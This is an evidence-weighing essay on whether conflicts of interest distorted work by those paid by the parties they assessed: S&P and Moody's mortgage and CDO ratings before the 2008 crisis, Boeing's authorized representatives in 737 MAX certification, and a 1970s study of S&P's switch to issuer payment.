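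In another much-quoted message, from December 2006, an S&P analyst hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The analyst was puzzling over how to model a CDO that held pieces of other CDOs, and ended the message with a typed smiley. It reads as gallows humor from someone who doubted the product, but it is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The subcommittee's staff also distorted one quotation. A chart for the hearing quotes an S&P employee who proposes to discuss changing the criteria for CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals", and then adds, "Lose the CDO and lose the base business". In the original exchange, from August 2004, Gale Scott, a senior S&P manager, asked colleagues for their reactions to a trade paper's report. It said that some CDOs backed by real estate were selling without a Moody's rating, after Moody's had taken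 a more conservative approach. Richard Gugliada, who ran S&P's CDO ratings, replied that S&P had "no plans on changing our methodology". He made the remark about the base business while explaining Moody's behavior. Scott wrote the sentence about losing deals an hour later. The chart reversed the order of the two remarks, presented them as one person's and left out Gugliada's statement that S&P had no plans to change its methodology.

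Scott's sentence is still damaging, because it shows that a senior manager wanted to discuss a rating standard in order to keep business. The exchange does not show that the standard changed. The next day Frank Raiter, the head of mortgage ratings, forwarded the exchange with the comment that "we particularly like the bold language from a discovery perspective", a joke about how it would look to opposing lawyers. People who expect lawyers to read their email leave things out, so the surviving messages may also understate the pressure.

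### The mortgage model that S&P did not release

In May 2004 an S&P analyst, Yu-Tsung Chang, told two senior managers that the agency had lost a large deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho. S&P had demanded at least 10% more credit support (the cushion that absorbs losses before they reach the rated tranches) than Moody's. According to the deal's arranger, Moody's had required no credit support for two risks, including the risk that rising interest rates would leave the mortgages paying in less than the bonds paid out. Chang suggested counting that interest-rate risk for only the next three to five years, and downgrading the bonds later if rates rose too far.

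The only reason for the change was to compete with Moody's, and Chang did not argue that S&P had overestimated the risk. This is a clear case of catering. But the email was one analyst's request for advice, and nothing in it shows that S&P acted on the request. The description of Moody's standard also came from the arranger, who stood to gain if S&P believed it.

S&P used a model called LEVELS to set credit support for mortgage securities. In March 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research, wrote that S&P could have released version 6.0 of the model months earlier had it not needed to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. (Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, often because the borrower has documented little income.) In the same message he wrote that S&P had known "for some time", from loan data and from tests of version 6.0, that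 certain tranches needed more protection.

Those tranches were rated B and BB in subprime deals, and B, BB and BBB in Alt-A deals. So although the message is strong evidence that S&P delayed a correction for commercial reasons, it does not show that anyone there thought the AAA tranches of mortgage deals were unsafe. The correction could still have affected AAA ratings on CDOs, which banks built largely out of the riskier tranches.

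S&P told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it had bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002, and that the resulting equation predicted that adjustable-rate loans would default less often than fixed-rate ones. S&P thought this implausible and did not use the equation. It bought data on another 2.9 million loans in 2005 but said that none of the purchases produced anything usable before 2006.

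Raiter, who ran the mortgage group until 2005, disagreed. He testified that S&P's analysts had developed better methods, but that management would not pay to put them into the model because S&P already rated 92% or more of the market and greater accuracy would bring in no more revenue. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) lists the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes of the agencies' failure.

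Parisi and Raiter give different commercial reasons for the delay. Parisi thought a stricter model would lose deals, while Raiter thought S&P's position was so secure that a better model was not worth buying. Both reasons count as bending if investors would have paid for accuracy. If S&P's technical explanation is right, S&P had an honest reason for the delay. Parisi's account deserves the most weight of the three because Parisi wrote it to colleagues at the time, two years before anyone needed an excuse.

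S&P eventually tightened the model. In May 2006 a UBS banker who had heard about the plan warned that S&P's ratings could end up five notches below Moody's, that this would kill S&P's residential business, and that UBS might turn to Moody's and Fitch alone. Thomas Warrack, a senior manager, assured a colleague that S&P had not meant to lose a significant number of deals. S&P still went ahead in July, and required 40% more loss protection for the investment-grade tranches of new subprime deals. Banks may have exploited the advance notice. That October a Deutsche Bank trader wrote of a theory in the market that banks had "crammed" bad loans into late June deals to beat the revision.

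### The CDO model and the ratings already issued

S&P's model for CDOs, called Evaluator, ran 100,000 simulations of how a pool of assets might default. A new version, Evaluator 3, appeared ready in the summer of 2005, but S&P took more than a year to put it into use because it had to decide what to do about CDOs it had already rated. If the new model was better, S&P would have to explain why it did not apply the model to those CDOs too.

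In June 2005 a senior manager explained that S&P lacked the models and staff to rerun every deal, and that some colleagues doubted that doing so "would be the responsible thing to do to the market". In October another manager gave similar reasons for S&P's general practice of leaving old ratings alone when its assumptions changed. By November a Morgan Stanley banker was complaining that his business was "on 'pause'" until S&P decided. An S&P manager who could not get an answer for the banker wrote to a colleague, "Lord help our f\*\*king scam". The manager was exasperated with S&P's indecision, but may also have meant something more by "scam".

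That winter S&P worked on "tolerance bands", under which an old deal could keep its rating if the new model's result was close enough. Under a draft policy of May 2006, S&P would leave a rating unchanged even if the deal missed by more than three notches because of its performance, as long as it still passed the old model. The subcommittee could not determine whether S&P ever did this screening. In March 2007 a senior executive asked why the changes of mid-2006 had not affected any outstanding deals and whether S&P should apply them now. The executive was still asking in July, when the mass downgrades had begun.

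S&P also declined to retest mortgage securities, telling investigators that a loan pool's actual payment record predicted losses better than a model. This argument has some merit for old loans, but many of the loans in these pools were less than a year old, and their borrowers had never had to pay while house prices were falling. Several S&P managers and analysts told the subcommittee that the real reasons for not retesting were a lack of staff and fear of disrupting the market.

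S&P could have afforded the staff. Issuers paid surveillance fees of $35,000 to $50,000 per deal, and the agencies' operating margins averaged 53% from 2000 to 2007. The fear of disruption is harder to attribute to the issuer-pays model. Sudden downgrades would have hurt investors who already owned the securities as well as the banks, so an agency paid by investors might have hesitated too. New buyers had the opposite interest. One withdrew from a Goldman Sachs deal after learning that S&P had used the old method, because it expected a downgrade once the new one took effect.

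The best evidence comes from S&P's own executives. According to the Justice Department, they admitted that S&P decided when to test and release updates to the CDO model at least partly based on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. The delay was therefore, to some extent, a concession to the issuers that paid it, but the admission doesn't establish how much shorter the delay would otherwise have been.

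### Eleven days on Vertical

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also used one deal to show how commercial pressure reaches an individual rating. On March 30, 2007, an S&P analyst reported that UBS wanted to close a CDO, Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, in ten days. The UBS banker had refused for the third time to model the cash flows according to S&P's criteria and had accused the analyst of jeopardizing the deal.

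On April 5 a manager passed the complaint to superiors and said a smooth closing was unlikely. A senior director replied that there was no reason to tolerate the lack of cooperation and added, "Deals likely not to perform." The same day the analyst reported that a tranche meant to be rated BBB was failing the model by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), even though a colleague had "tried a lot of ways to have the model passed".

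On April 6 the analyst found an error in S&P's modeling that had been "more punitive than necessary". Once the analyst corrected it, the deal passed. On April 10 S&P rated eight of the nine tranches investment grade, including three at AAA. Moody's gave similar ratings but by October had cut all but one tranche to junk. S&P later gave all nine its default grade.

The error may well have been real, and correcting it was proper, but the timing of the search was a problem. If a model contains as many mistakes that help issuers as mistakes that hurt them, and analysts search only when a deal fails, they will find only the ones that hurt issuers. Ratings can then drift upward even if every correction is honest.

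The senior director's prediction is the closest the episode comes to private knowledge that contradicted a published rating. But the director was not doing the analysis and made the prediction in a single sentence, without saying which tranches would fail. The buyers of Vertical had a stronger case against the seller, UBS, whose own staff called the securities "crap" in internal email. A court ordered UBS to set aside $35 million for a possible award to one investor, and dismissed S&P and Moody's from the suit.

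### Analysts and clients at Moody's

Former Moody's employees also described pressure on individual analysts. Richard Michalek, a senior analyst, testified about a meeting with Brian Clarkson, who had just become head of structured finance. Clarkson had asked investment banks which analysts were difficult, and Michalek was one of two they named for making too many comments on deal documents. Clarkson said he had fired another analyst after clients complained, and asked why he should not fire Michalek too.

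Michalek also said that Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs had each asked Moody's to keep him off their deals. Gary Witt, his superior for part of this time, corroborated the account. Yuri Yoshizawa, who ran Moody's derivatives group, agreed that banks asked for analysts to be removed from deals and that she had removed some. She said she did this to protect her analysts from abusive bankers. When asked, she could not recall ever banning a banker instead.

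Froeba (2010), a former Moody's senior vice president, told the crisis commission that analysts had once feared getting an answer wrong, although hardly anyone lost a job over it. Later, Froeba said, they feared reducing Moody's market share, and began to hear of people who had lost their jobs for "identifying risks and describing them accurately". These witnesses had left the company and some had grievances, but their accounts agree with each other and with documents from the time. Managers received regular figures on market share and had to account for missed deals. In October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, managing directors were asked in a message whether a fall in their share of deals, from over 98% to 94%, was a reason for concern.

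A bank that can have strict analysts removed can influence who rates its deals, as well as shop for ratings. This influence may have mattered more than pressure over any one deal.

The records also include cases where Moody's resisted commercial pressure. In June 2007, Merrill Lynch accepted a higher fee for a CDO on the assumption that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis should be independent of the fee. It had already lost deals because of its stricter approach in 2004. Lehman Brothers' research at the time found that BBB tranches without a Moody's rating generally had to pay investors 1.5 to 2 percentage points more, so at least some buyers could tell a strict agency from a lenient one.

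### The best case for honest error

In September 2007 an anonymous Moody's managing director told management that its mistakes made the firm look "either incompetent at credit analysis, or like we sold our soul to the devil", or a bit of both. There are good reasons to take the incompetence explanation seriously.

The agencies had almost no relevant historical data. Most of their subprime records went back only to the mid-1990s, and house prices had risen ever since. A former Moody's manager compared relying on this data to forecasting Hawaii's weather from a century of Antarctic weather. In September 2005 S&P published a simulation of a housing downturn that showed defaults only in the lowest-rated deals. The head of Moody's mortgage ratings told the crisis commission that the agency had not believed there was a national housing bubble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator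 that took no fees from issuers, had also written in 2004 that a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely.

Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and UBS, the rating agencies' largest CDO clients, also kept large holdings of senior CDO tranches and lost billions on them. They knew more about the loans than the agencies did and would probably not have held the securities if they had expected them to fail. Their losses are therefore better evidence that the banks and the agencies made the same mistake than the losses of outside investors, who had mostly relied on the ratings. The evidence is imperfect because traders who earn bonuses on this year's deals may not care much what their employer holds next year.

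In a 2011 article based largely on interviews with people in the market, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that separate groups of specialists had grown up around mortgage securities and CDOs, each with its own way of evaluating risk. CDO specialists had learned their methods on corporate debt. When banks began to fill CDOs with mortgage tranches, they took the mortgage specialists' ratings as given and put them into a model designed for companies. Neither group was responsible for asking whether all the mortgage tranches might fail together.

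Gugliada's account to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations fits this well. S&P had set the correlation between defaults at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 for mortgage securities. Gugliada said the crisis had shown that the second figure should have been 80 or 90. S&P had taken the corporate number and adjusted it slightly. An error of that size is enough to invalidate a CDO's AAA rating. Changing who paid S&P would not have merged the two departments.

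Some failures had blameworthy causes that were unrelated to the issuers' fees. For example, Raiter testified about the unverified loan data that S&P's managers discouraged analysts from even using the term "due diligence" because they feared legal liability. Managers at an agency paid by investors could have had the same fear.

### Where the records contradict it

An agency that chose not to learn has less excuse for its ignorance. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, although it says it improved the model in other ways. Clarkson had objected in 2000 that nobody had shown what revenue such spending would bring. Until December 2006 Moody's did not use the model for subprime loans. It rated each new subprime pool by comparing it with pools it had already rated, so the benchmark could slip if lending standards slipped a little each year. Witt,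 who rewrote part of the CDO method on nights and weekends, thought Moody's was spending far too little to get these ratings right, although he did not think at the time that it was getting them wrong.

Exceptions are even harder to explain as forecasting errors, because the analyst states the standard and then departs from it. In February 2006 S&P thought Bear Stearns had overestimated how much would be recovered on defaulted loans in three deals, but it let them through on the understanding that Bear would fix the problem in future deals. In February 2007 a Chase banker complained that Moody's rating would be three notches below another agency's. A Moody's manager replied that a colleague was looking into adjustments to the methodology that "should be a benefit to you folks".

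Bankers cited earlier exceptions as precedents. A Moody's analyst complained in 2006 that Credit Suisse was exploiting both the precedents and the "light" reviews that overworked analysts gave its deals. The files show that both agencies sometimes relaxed a standard they believed in because a client was in a hurry or unhappy. But the subcommittee was looking for such concessions, so the share of deals that received one can't be determined from the files.

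The honest-error account is weakest in 2007. On February 3 Ernestine Warner, who ran S&P's surveillance of mortgage ratings, told her superior, Peter D'Erchia, that a colleague thought the ratings were "not going to hold through 2007". She said her group lacked the staff to start downgrading earlier, though she later told the subcommittee that her resources had been adequate. D'Erchia said that he had pressed for more downgrades, that the head of structured finance ratings had disagreed, and that he then received a poor evaluation. Both he and Warner later lost their surveillance posts.

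On July 3, a senior executive said that Warner's group had been able to downgrade a security only after actual losses, and preferably by no more than three notches. S&P began the mass downgrades a week later. For five months, some of its staff had expected the ratings to fail, while S&P kept issuing new ones, including those on Vertical.

### What S&P and Moody's admitted

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half of it a federal penalty and half for 19 states and the District of Columbia. According to the Justice Department's summary of the agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that it had promised investors that business relationships would not affect its ratings. Besides the admission about its CDO model, it acknowledged that relevant people in the company knew in 2007 that many of the loans were delinquent and that losses were probable. Its representatives still continued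 to issue and confirm positive ratings without adjusting them for the downgrades they expected. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in revenge for its 2011 decisions on the US credit rating.

S&P did not admit to breaking any law, as the radio reporter Zarroli noted on the day. A Justice Department official said that S&P had admitted "allowing the pursuit of profits to bias its ratings", but its acknowledgments about model updates and about ratings in 2007 were narrower than that. S&P's lawyers had good reason to keep them narrow, so what S&P did acknowledge is more reliable than an accusation or a former employee's memory.

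Moody's settled with the Justice Department and a group of states in January 2017 for about $864 million, also without admitting liability. It acknowledged that it had rated some structured securities by a more lenient standard than the one it had published, and had not told the public about the difference. Moody's may have sincerely believed the published standard was too strict, but that would not explain why it didn't announce the more lenient one. Because both companies settled, no court decided how many of their ratings would have been lower if someone else had been paying.

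## Internal records and inquiries on the 737 MAX

The relevant records are those showing that Boeing's salaried representatives discussed concerns with colleagues but kept them from the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four such cases on the MAX, after conducting two dozen interviews and collecting about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

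Four cases among some 1,500 representatives are weak evidence of how representatives usually behaved. The committee was looking for failures and did not count the concerns that representatives did pass on. The cases are better evidence of why concerns sometimes did not reach the FAA.

### A hazard rating that rested on four seconds

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

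During certification, a manufacturer grades each possible failure by its consequences. A catastrophic failure would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never cause one. Boeing's engineers tested an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, during a steadily tightening turn. They graded it hazardous, a less severe rating, assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and cut power to the stabilizer's motor. Pilots typically took about four seconds. Boeing did not rate the danger highly enough to require a second sensor.

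FAA guidance also supported the four-second figure. It presumed that pilots would take no more than four seconds to deal with a runaway stabilizer, a familiar malfunction in which the motor moves the stabilizer on its own. Boeing assumed that an unwanted activation would look to pilots like a runaway. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later found no studies to support the FAA's guidance. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. It also found that pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of the three flights it examined, which were the two that crashed and an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely.

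The assumption looks like an honest mistake, because an engineer on the FAA's payroll would probably have started from the same number. What Boeing did with it afterwards is harder to excuse. In March 2016 the company let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The committee found that Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures after this change. Boeing also did not update the relevant certification plans, and the FAA office that oversaw the company learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

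### Calling MCAS an addition to speed trim

In May 2013 a Boeing team opened an item in the company's compliance database about the name "MCAS". The item's author complained that every new buzzword cost Boeing and the airlines money by forcing them to change manuals and training. The proposed remedy was to drop the name and describe the software as a revision of speed trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically.

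According to minutes sent on June 7, the team was concerned that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the function externally as an addition to speed trim. More training could be expensive for Boeing, which had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest later had 200 firm orders, so the discount would have totaled at least $200 million.

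The team asked an authorized representative whether the plan was acceptable, and the representative agreed to it. The committee has no evidence that the representative told the FAA, though no specific rule required this.

Boeing disputed this account in a letter of September 3, 2020. Its lawyer wrote that the team had agreed to keep the name MCAS and had then closed the item. He or she added that Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years, and had expressly called it new. The committee answered that the letter omitted the rest of the decision, which was how Boeing would describe MCAS to outsiders. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS and that MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system. But the minutes record a plan to play down the software, and Boeing's letter does not account for that plan.

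This case has the clearest commercial motive of the four, and it favours bending. An engineer paid by the FAA might well have agreed that MCAS belonged with speed trim, but seems much less likely to have approved a plan to avoid FAA scrutiny without telling the agency. However, the representative may have considered only whether the description was accurate; their reasons are unknown. Also, MCAS in 2013 was still the weaker version, which could act only in conditions that airliners rarely meet, so nobody was knowingly playing down the system that later crashed two aircraft.

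### The question about repeated activation

On June 13, 2016, a few months after the redesign, a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer so that the plane flies steadily without constant force on the controls. An engineer who was also an authorized representative studied the flight data and recommended a formal review. The same engineer had asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The system's repeated countering of the pilots' trim and its vulnerability to a single sensor failure contributed to both crashes.

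When an engineer asked on June 15 what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. MCAS activated on faulty data more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian flight. On June 20 an engineer wrote that repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, which is essentially what happened in both accidents.

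Participants in a review meeting on June 22 found "no real requirement violation". They agreed to a small change in the angle at which MCAS would activate, and decided they didn't need to redesign the system to handle faulty data or run more flight tests. Boeing later told the committee that its engineers and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, the company said it had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one. It had recorded the reasoning in an email, not in its formal certification documents. Indonesian investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator and found that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

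The representative knew that MCAS could counteract the pilot's commands and raised the matter inside Boeing, but did not take it to the FAA. No rule required doing so. Honest error explains this better than giving in to pressure does. The representative asked the right questions, and the answers gave a technical reason to stop asking. The messages the committee quotes contain no threat or delivery date, although the minutes describe the adjustment as an easy fix involving little work. An FAA engineer who heard that MCAS shut itself down might have believed it too, but could have asked for proof without questioning the judgment of colleagues.

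Boeing as a whole has less excuse, because it had already put a safer version of MCAS on a military refuelling aircraft. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

On November 1, 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about their simulator sessions. One, with help from a colleague, had dealt with the unwanted stabilizer movement in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating to catastrophic, assuming that not all pilots would recognize the problem quickly enough.

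Boeing kept the lower rating. Between 2015 and 2018 it issued six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements, all recording that it would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received copies. The committee found no sign that any of the four told the FAA. Boeing found no record of sharing the document and said it had no obligation to do so.

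There is a decent case for honest error. The typical reaction time matched the FAA's own guidance, and Boeing's engineers wrote down the slow one for colleagues to read. The wording hardly changed between versions, even though the 2016 redesign had quadrupled the distance MCAS could move the stabilizer, so the engineers may have copied an old paragraph without thinking about it. Someone who receives a technical document may not notice one line in it. Within Boeing, even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing about the slow reaction, the reliance on one sensor or the repeated activation. If nobody told Teal, the failure to tell the FAA was not necessarily deliberate.

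However, the result bore directly on the hazard rating. A catastrophic rating would have obliged Boeing to protect MCAS against the failure of one sensor, and would have made simulator training harder to avoid. Two pilots are too few to estimate how many others would be slow, but one slow pilot out of two was a good reason to test more. If FAA engineers had reviewed the document, the agency would have had the figure without anyone having to report it. Delegation therefore helps explain why the FAA didn't know. These documents don't show whether Boeing's commercial interests also kept the representatives quiet.

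### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software tied this alert to an optional display, so the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing blamed its supplier, but it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the fault.

In August 2017, five months after the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing noticed that an alert did not work on some of the aircraft. An authorized representative agreed to postpone the repair until the launch of a new version of the MAX in 2020 and did not inform the FAA. Boeing prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 explained how the alert was meant to work but did not mention the fault.

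A rule did apply in this case. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the committee in July 2019 that the MAX did not need the alert to meet safety regulations, but that once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to install it in working order on every MAX it built. Elwell did not say what representatives had to report. Still, the representative acted for the FAA and knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match the design the agency had approved.

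The delay suggests that the representative bent to Boeing's interests, accepting a date that suited the company's product plans while deliveries continued. An FAA engineer might also have let Boeing wait, since the company did not consider the alert critical to safety, but the FAA would then have known and could have insisted that Boeing tell the airlines. Here, too, the committee quotes no threat or order to keep quiet, although many representatives reported pressure in a 2016 Boeing survey.

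### Would representatives appointed by the FAA have spoken up?

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the older one encouraged independence. The engineer said delegates under that system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide things as the FAA would. If the engineer is right, at least some of the silence about the MAX came from letting Boeing choose the representatives.

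The evidence for this is thin. The FAA very rarely removed delegates even under the older system, and one removal took more than three years. Boeing also paid many of the old delegates, so the engineer's comparison is about who appointed and supervised them, not who paid them. The quality of communication may have mattered as much as loyalty. In February 2016 an authorized representative complained in an email that some Boeing groups gave the FAA detailed test plans while others gave none. The representative had no confidence that the FAA understood what it was accepting, or that colleagues were "doing the right thing" when they concurred, and called it a crisis in confidence. The representative was worried about doing the FAA's job badly, which suggests they still cared about it.

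### Where the inquiries disagree

The House committee's Democratic staff wrote their report partly to help members draft legislation, and it is the harshest of the official accounts. The emails and minutes it quotes are good evidence regardless of who selected them. Its judgments about blame call for more caution, and so does its suggestion that the FAA might have decided differently if the authorized representatives at Boeing had spoken up.

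The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gave the account most favorable to the existing certification system, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shares the work with designees. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao set up the committee in April 2019 to review the FAA's aircraft certification process. The committee found the system effective and a significant contributor to the world's safest aviation system. It reported that the FAA initially considered 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans suitable for Boeing to manage and kept the other 58, and that the balance shifted toward Boeing as the agency's confidence in the design grew. The committee also asked a wide range of experts whether treating the MAX as an entirely new design would have made it safer, and reported that all of them said no.

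The Special Committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and finding fault was not part of its mandate, so its approval is weak evidence on whether any certifier gave in to pressure. The committee also relied on a fall in the death rate on air carriers, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019. The 2019 figure can't include the two MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year on foreign airlines and killed 346 people. Spread over the roughly one billion passengers who fly in the United States each year, those deaths alone would come to about 35 per 100 million. More than half of the period also predates ODA's full introduction in 2009.

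The Joint Authorities Technical Review of October 2019 came closest to considering what would have happened if the FAA had done more of the checking itself. In passages that the House committee quotes, the panel judged that FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would likely have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency works through a difficult design question. That paper would likely have identified the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The MAX project produced 88 issue papers, none specifically on MCAS.

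This is the best evidence that closer FAA involvement would have exposed the hazard, though the quoted passages contain no prediction that the design would have been different. It is evidence about what the FAA knew more than about who paid the certifiers. The FAA, which alone could decide what to delegate, had initially kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It then delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, less than three months before certification.

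In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general took a position between those of the other inquiries. The auditors concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But they found that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, and that the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash. They also found that the process and structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure its personnel were adequately independent. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the auditors' recommendations.

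These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Investigators who ask whether people followed the process will mostly find that they did, because the process seldom told representatives to report their concerns. In early 2019, the FAA's draft review of MCAS found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no instance of non-compliance. Representatives could yield to Boeing's influence without breaking a rule, so a finding of compliance can't rule that out. The inspector general's finding on independence means that representatives lacked adequate protection from that influence, but it does not establish that the influence changed any particular decision.

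### FAA managers who overruled their own experts

The House committee's own examples suggest that FAA managers, who were on the government's payroll, sometimes resisted Boeing no better than certifiers on Boeing's payroll did. If so, Boeing's paying the certifiers cannot fully explain the failures in certification.

One dispute concerned the cables that control the MAX's rudder. FAA rules require manufacturers to limit the danger when an engine breaks apart and throws fragments into the aircraft. In 1989 fragments from a DC-10's tail engine cut its hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that new engines on the 737 would mean re-examining how well the design protected the flight controls. Yet in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the MAX's design.

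At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. The agency convened an oversight board, which called in a panel of four more engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the proposed method fell below the minimum safety level required by regulation, and the board backed this finding. The responsible FAA manager replied that the agency had considered the recommendations and followed all its rules and procedures. This reply closed the matter, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

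The other dispute was about lightning protection on the 787. The plane is largely carbon fibre, which does not conduct electricity well, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a strike and keep it from igniting the fuel. In late 2018 Boeing stopped using the foil, and it built about 40 sets of wings that way before getting FAA approval. The FAA's Boeing oversight office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision on March 1. That June an FAA employee objected in a memo that managers were delegating the safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

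Managers are entitled to overrule their experts, and they may have been right in these two disputes. The committee reports no accident from either decision. An earlier case had a clearer outcome. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who had also sat on the rudder-cable board, testified that an FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without one. The FAA grounded the fleet after two battery incidents in January 2013, and then required a steel container.

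None of these managers drew a salary from Boeing, but the company could still influence them through its appeals, its delivery dates and the cost of scrapping finished work. One FAA official told committee staff that Boeing had gamed the system by building the wings first, so that a refusal would look unreasonable. FAA staff could also stay silent for no commercial reason. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS, because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the FAA offices that handled oversight and pilot training. Their silence looks much like that of Boeing's representatives, so an unreported concern does not always show deference to an employer.

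The specialists who objected to the rudder cables, however, worked for the FAA, and they refused to sign and forced a formal review. The committee found nothing comparable from the representatives in the four MAX cases. It chose both sets of examples, so the contrast may be exaggerated, but it suggests that engineers find it easier to object when the regulator employs them. Managers can still ignore their objections, and changing who pays the certifier would do little to prevent that.

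### The criminal cases

The criminal cases were about what Boeing told the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements. On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the Justice Department deferred prosecution. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The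 department then agreed not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the case at its request in November 2025. These cases leave the conduct of the authorized representatives unsettled. The technical pilots dealt with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, whereas the representatives were supposed to act for the FAA. Prosecutors also had to prove deliberate deception, and a representative could have favored Boeing in choosing what to pass on without intending to deceive anyone.

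## Statistical comparisons of ratings by who paid

Internal records can show why an analyst or engineer made a particular decision, but not how often money changed the result. Economists can estimate how often this happened in credit ratings, because several agencies often rate the same bond and thousands of rated bonds later default or pay in full. Nobody can do the same for aircraft, because new designs are rare and the FAA cannot repeat the MAX's certification with engineers paid by someone other than Boeing.

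### S&P before and after 1974

The nearest thing to a natural experiment happened in the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different people. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. If companies had become safer after 1974, both agencies' ratings should have risen and the gap between them stayed the same.

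S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but no different once issuers paid. In an earlier summary with the same title, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) describe the sample as corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, and put S&P's average increase at about 20% of a rating category. That is equivalent to one bond in five moving up from A to AA and the rest staying the same. The increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

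S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade or probably paid higher fees. A general change in its methods should have affected other bonds too, so the study is strong evidence that payment changed the ratings. But it covers only one agency's switch to charging issuers, and its benchmark, Moody's, already charged them. S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, which doesn't show whether the earlier, lower ratings or the later, higher ones were correct.

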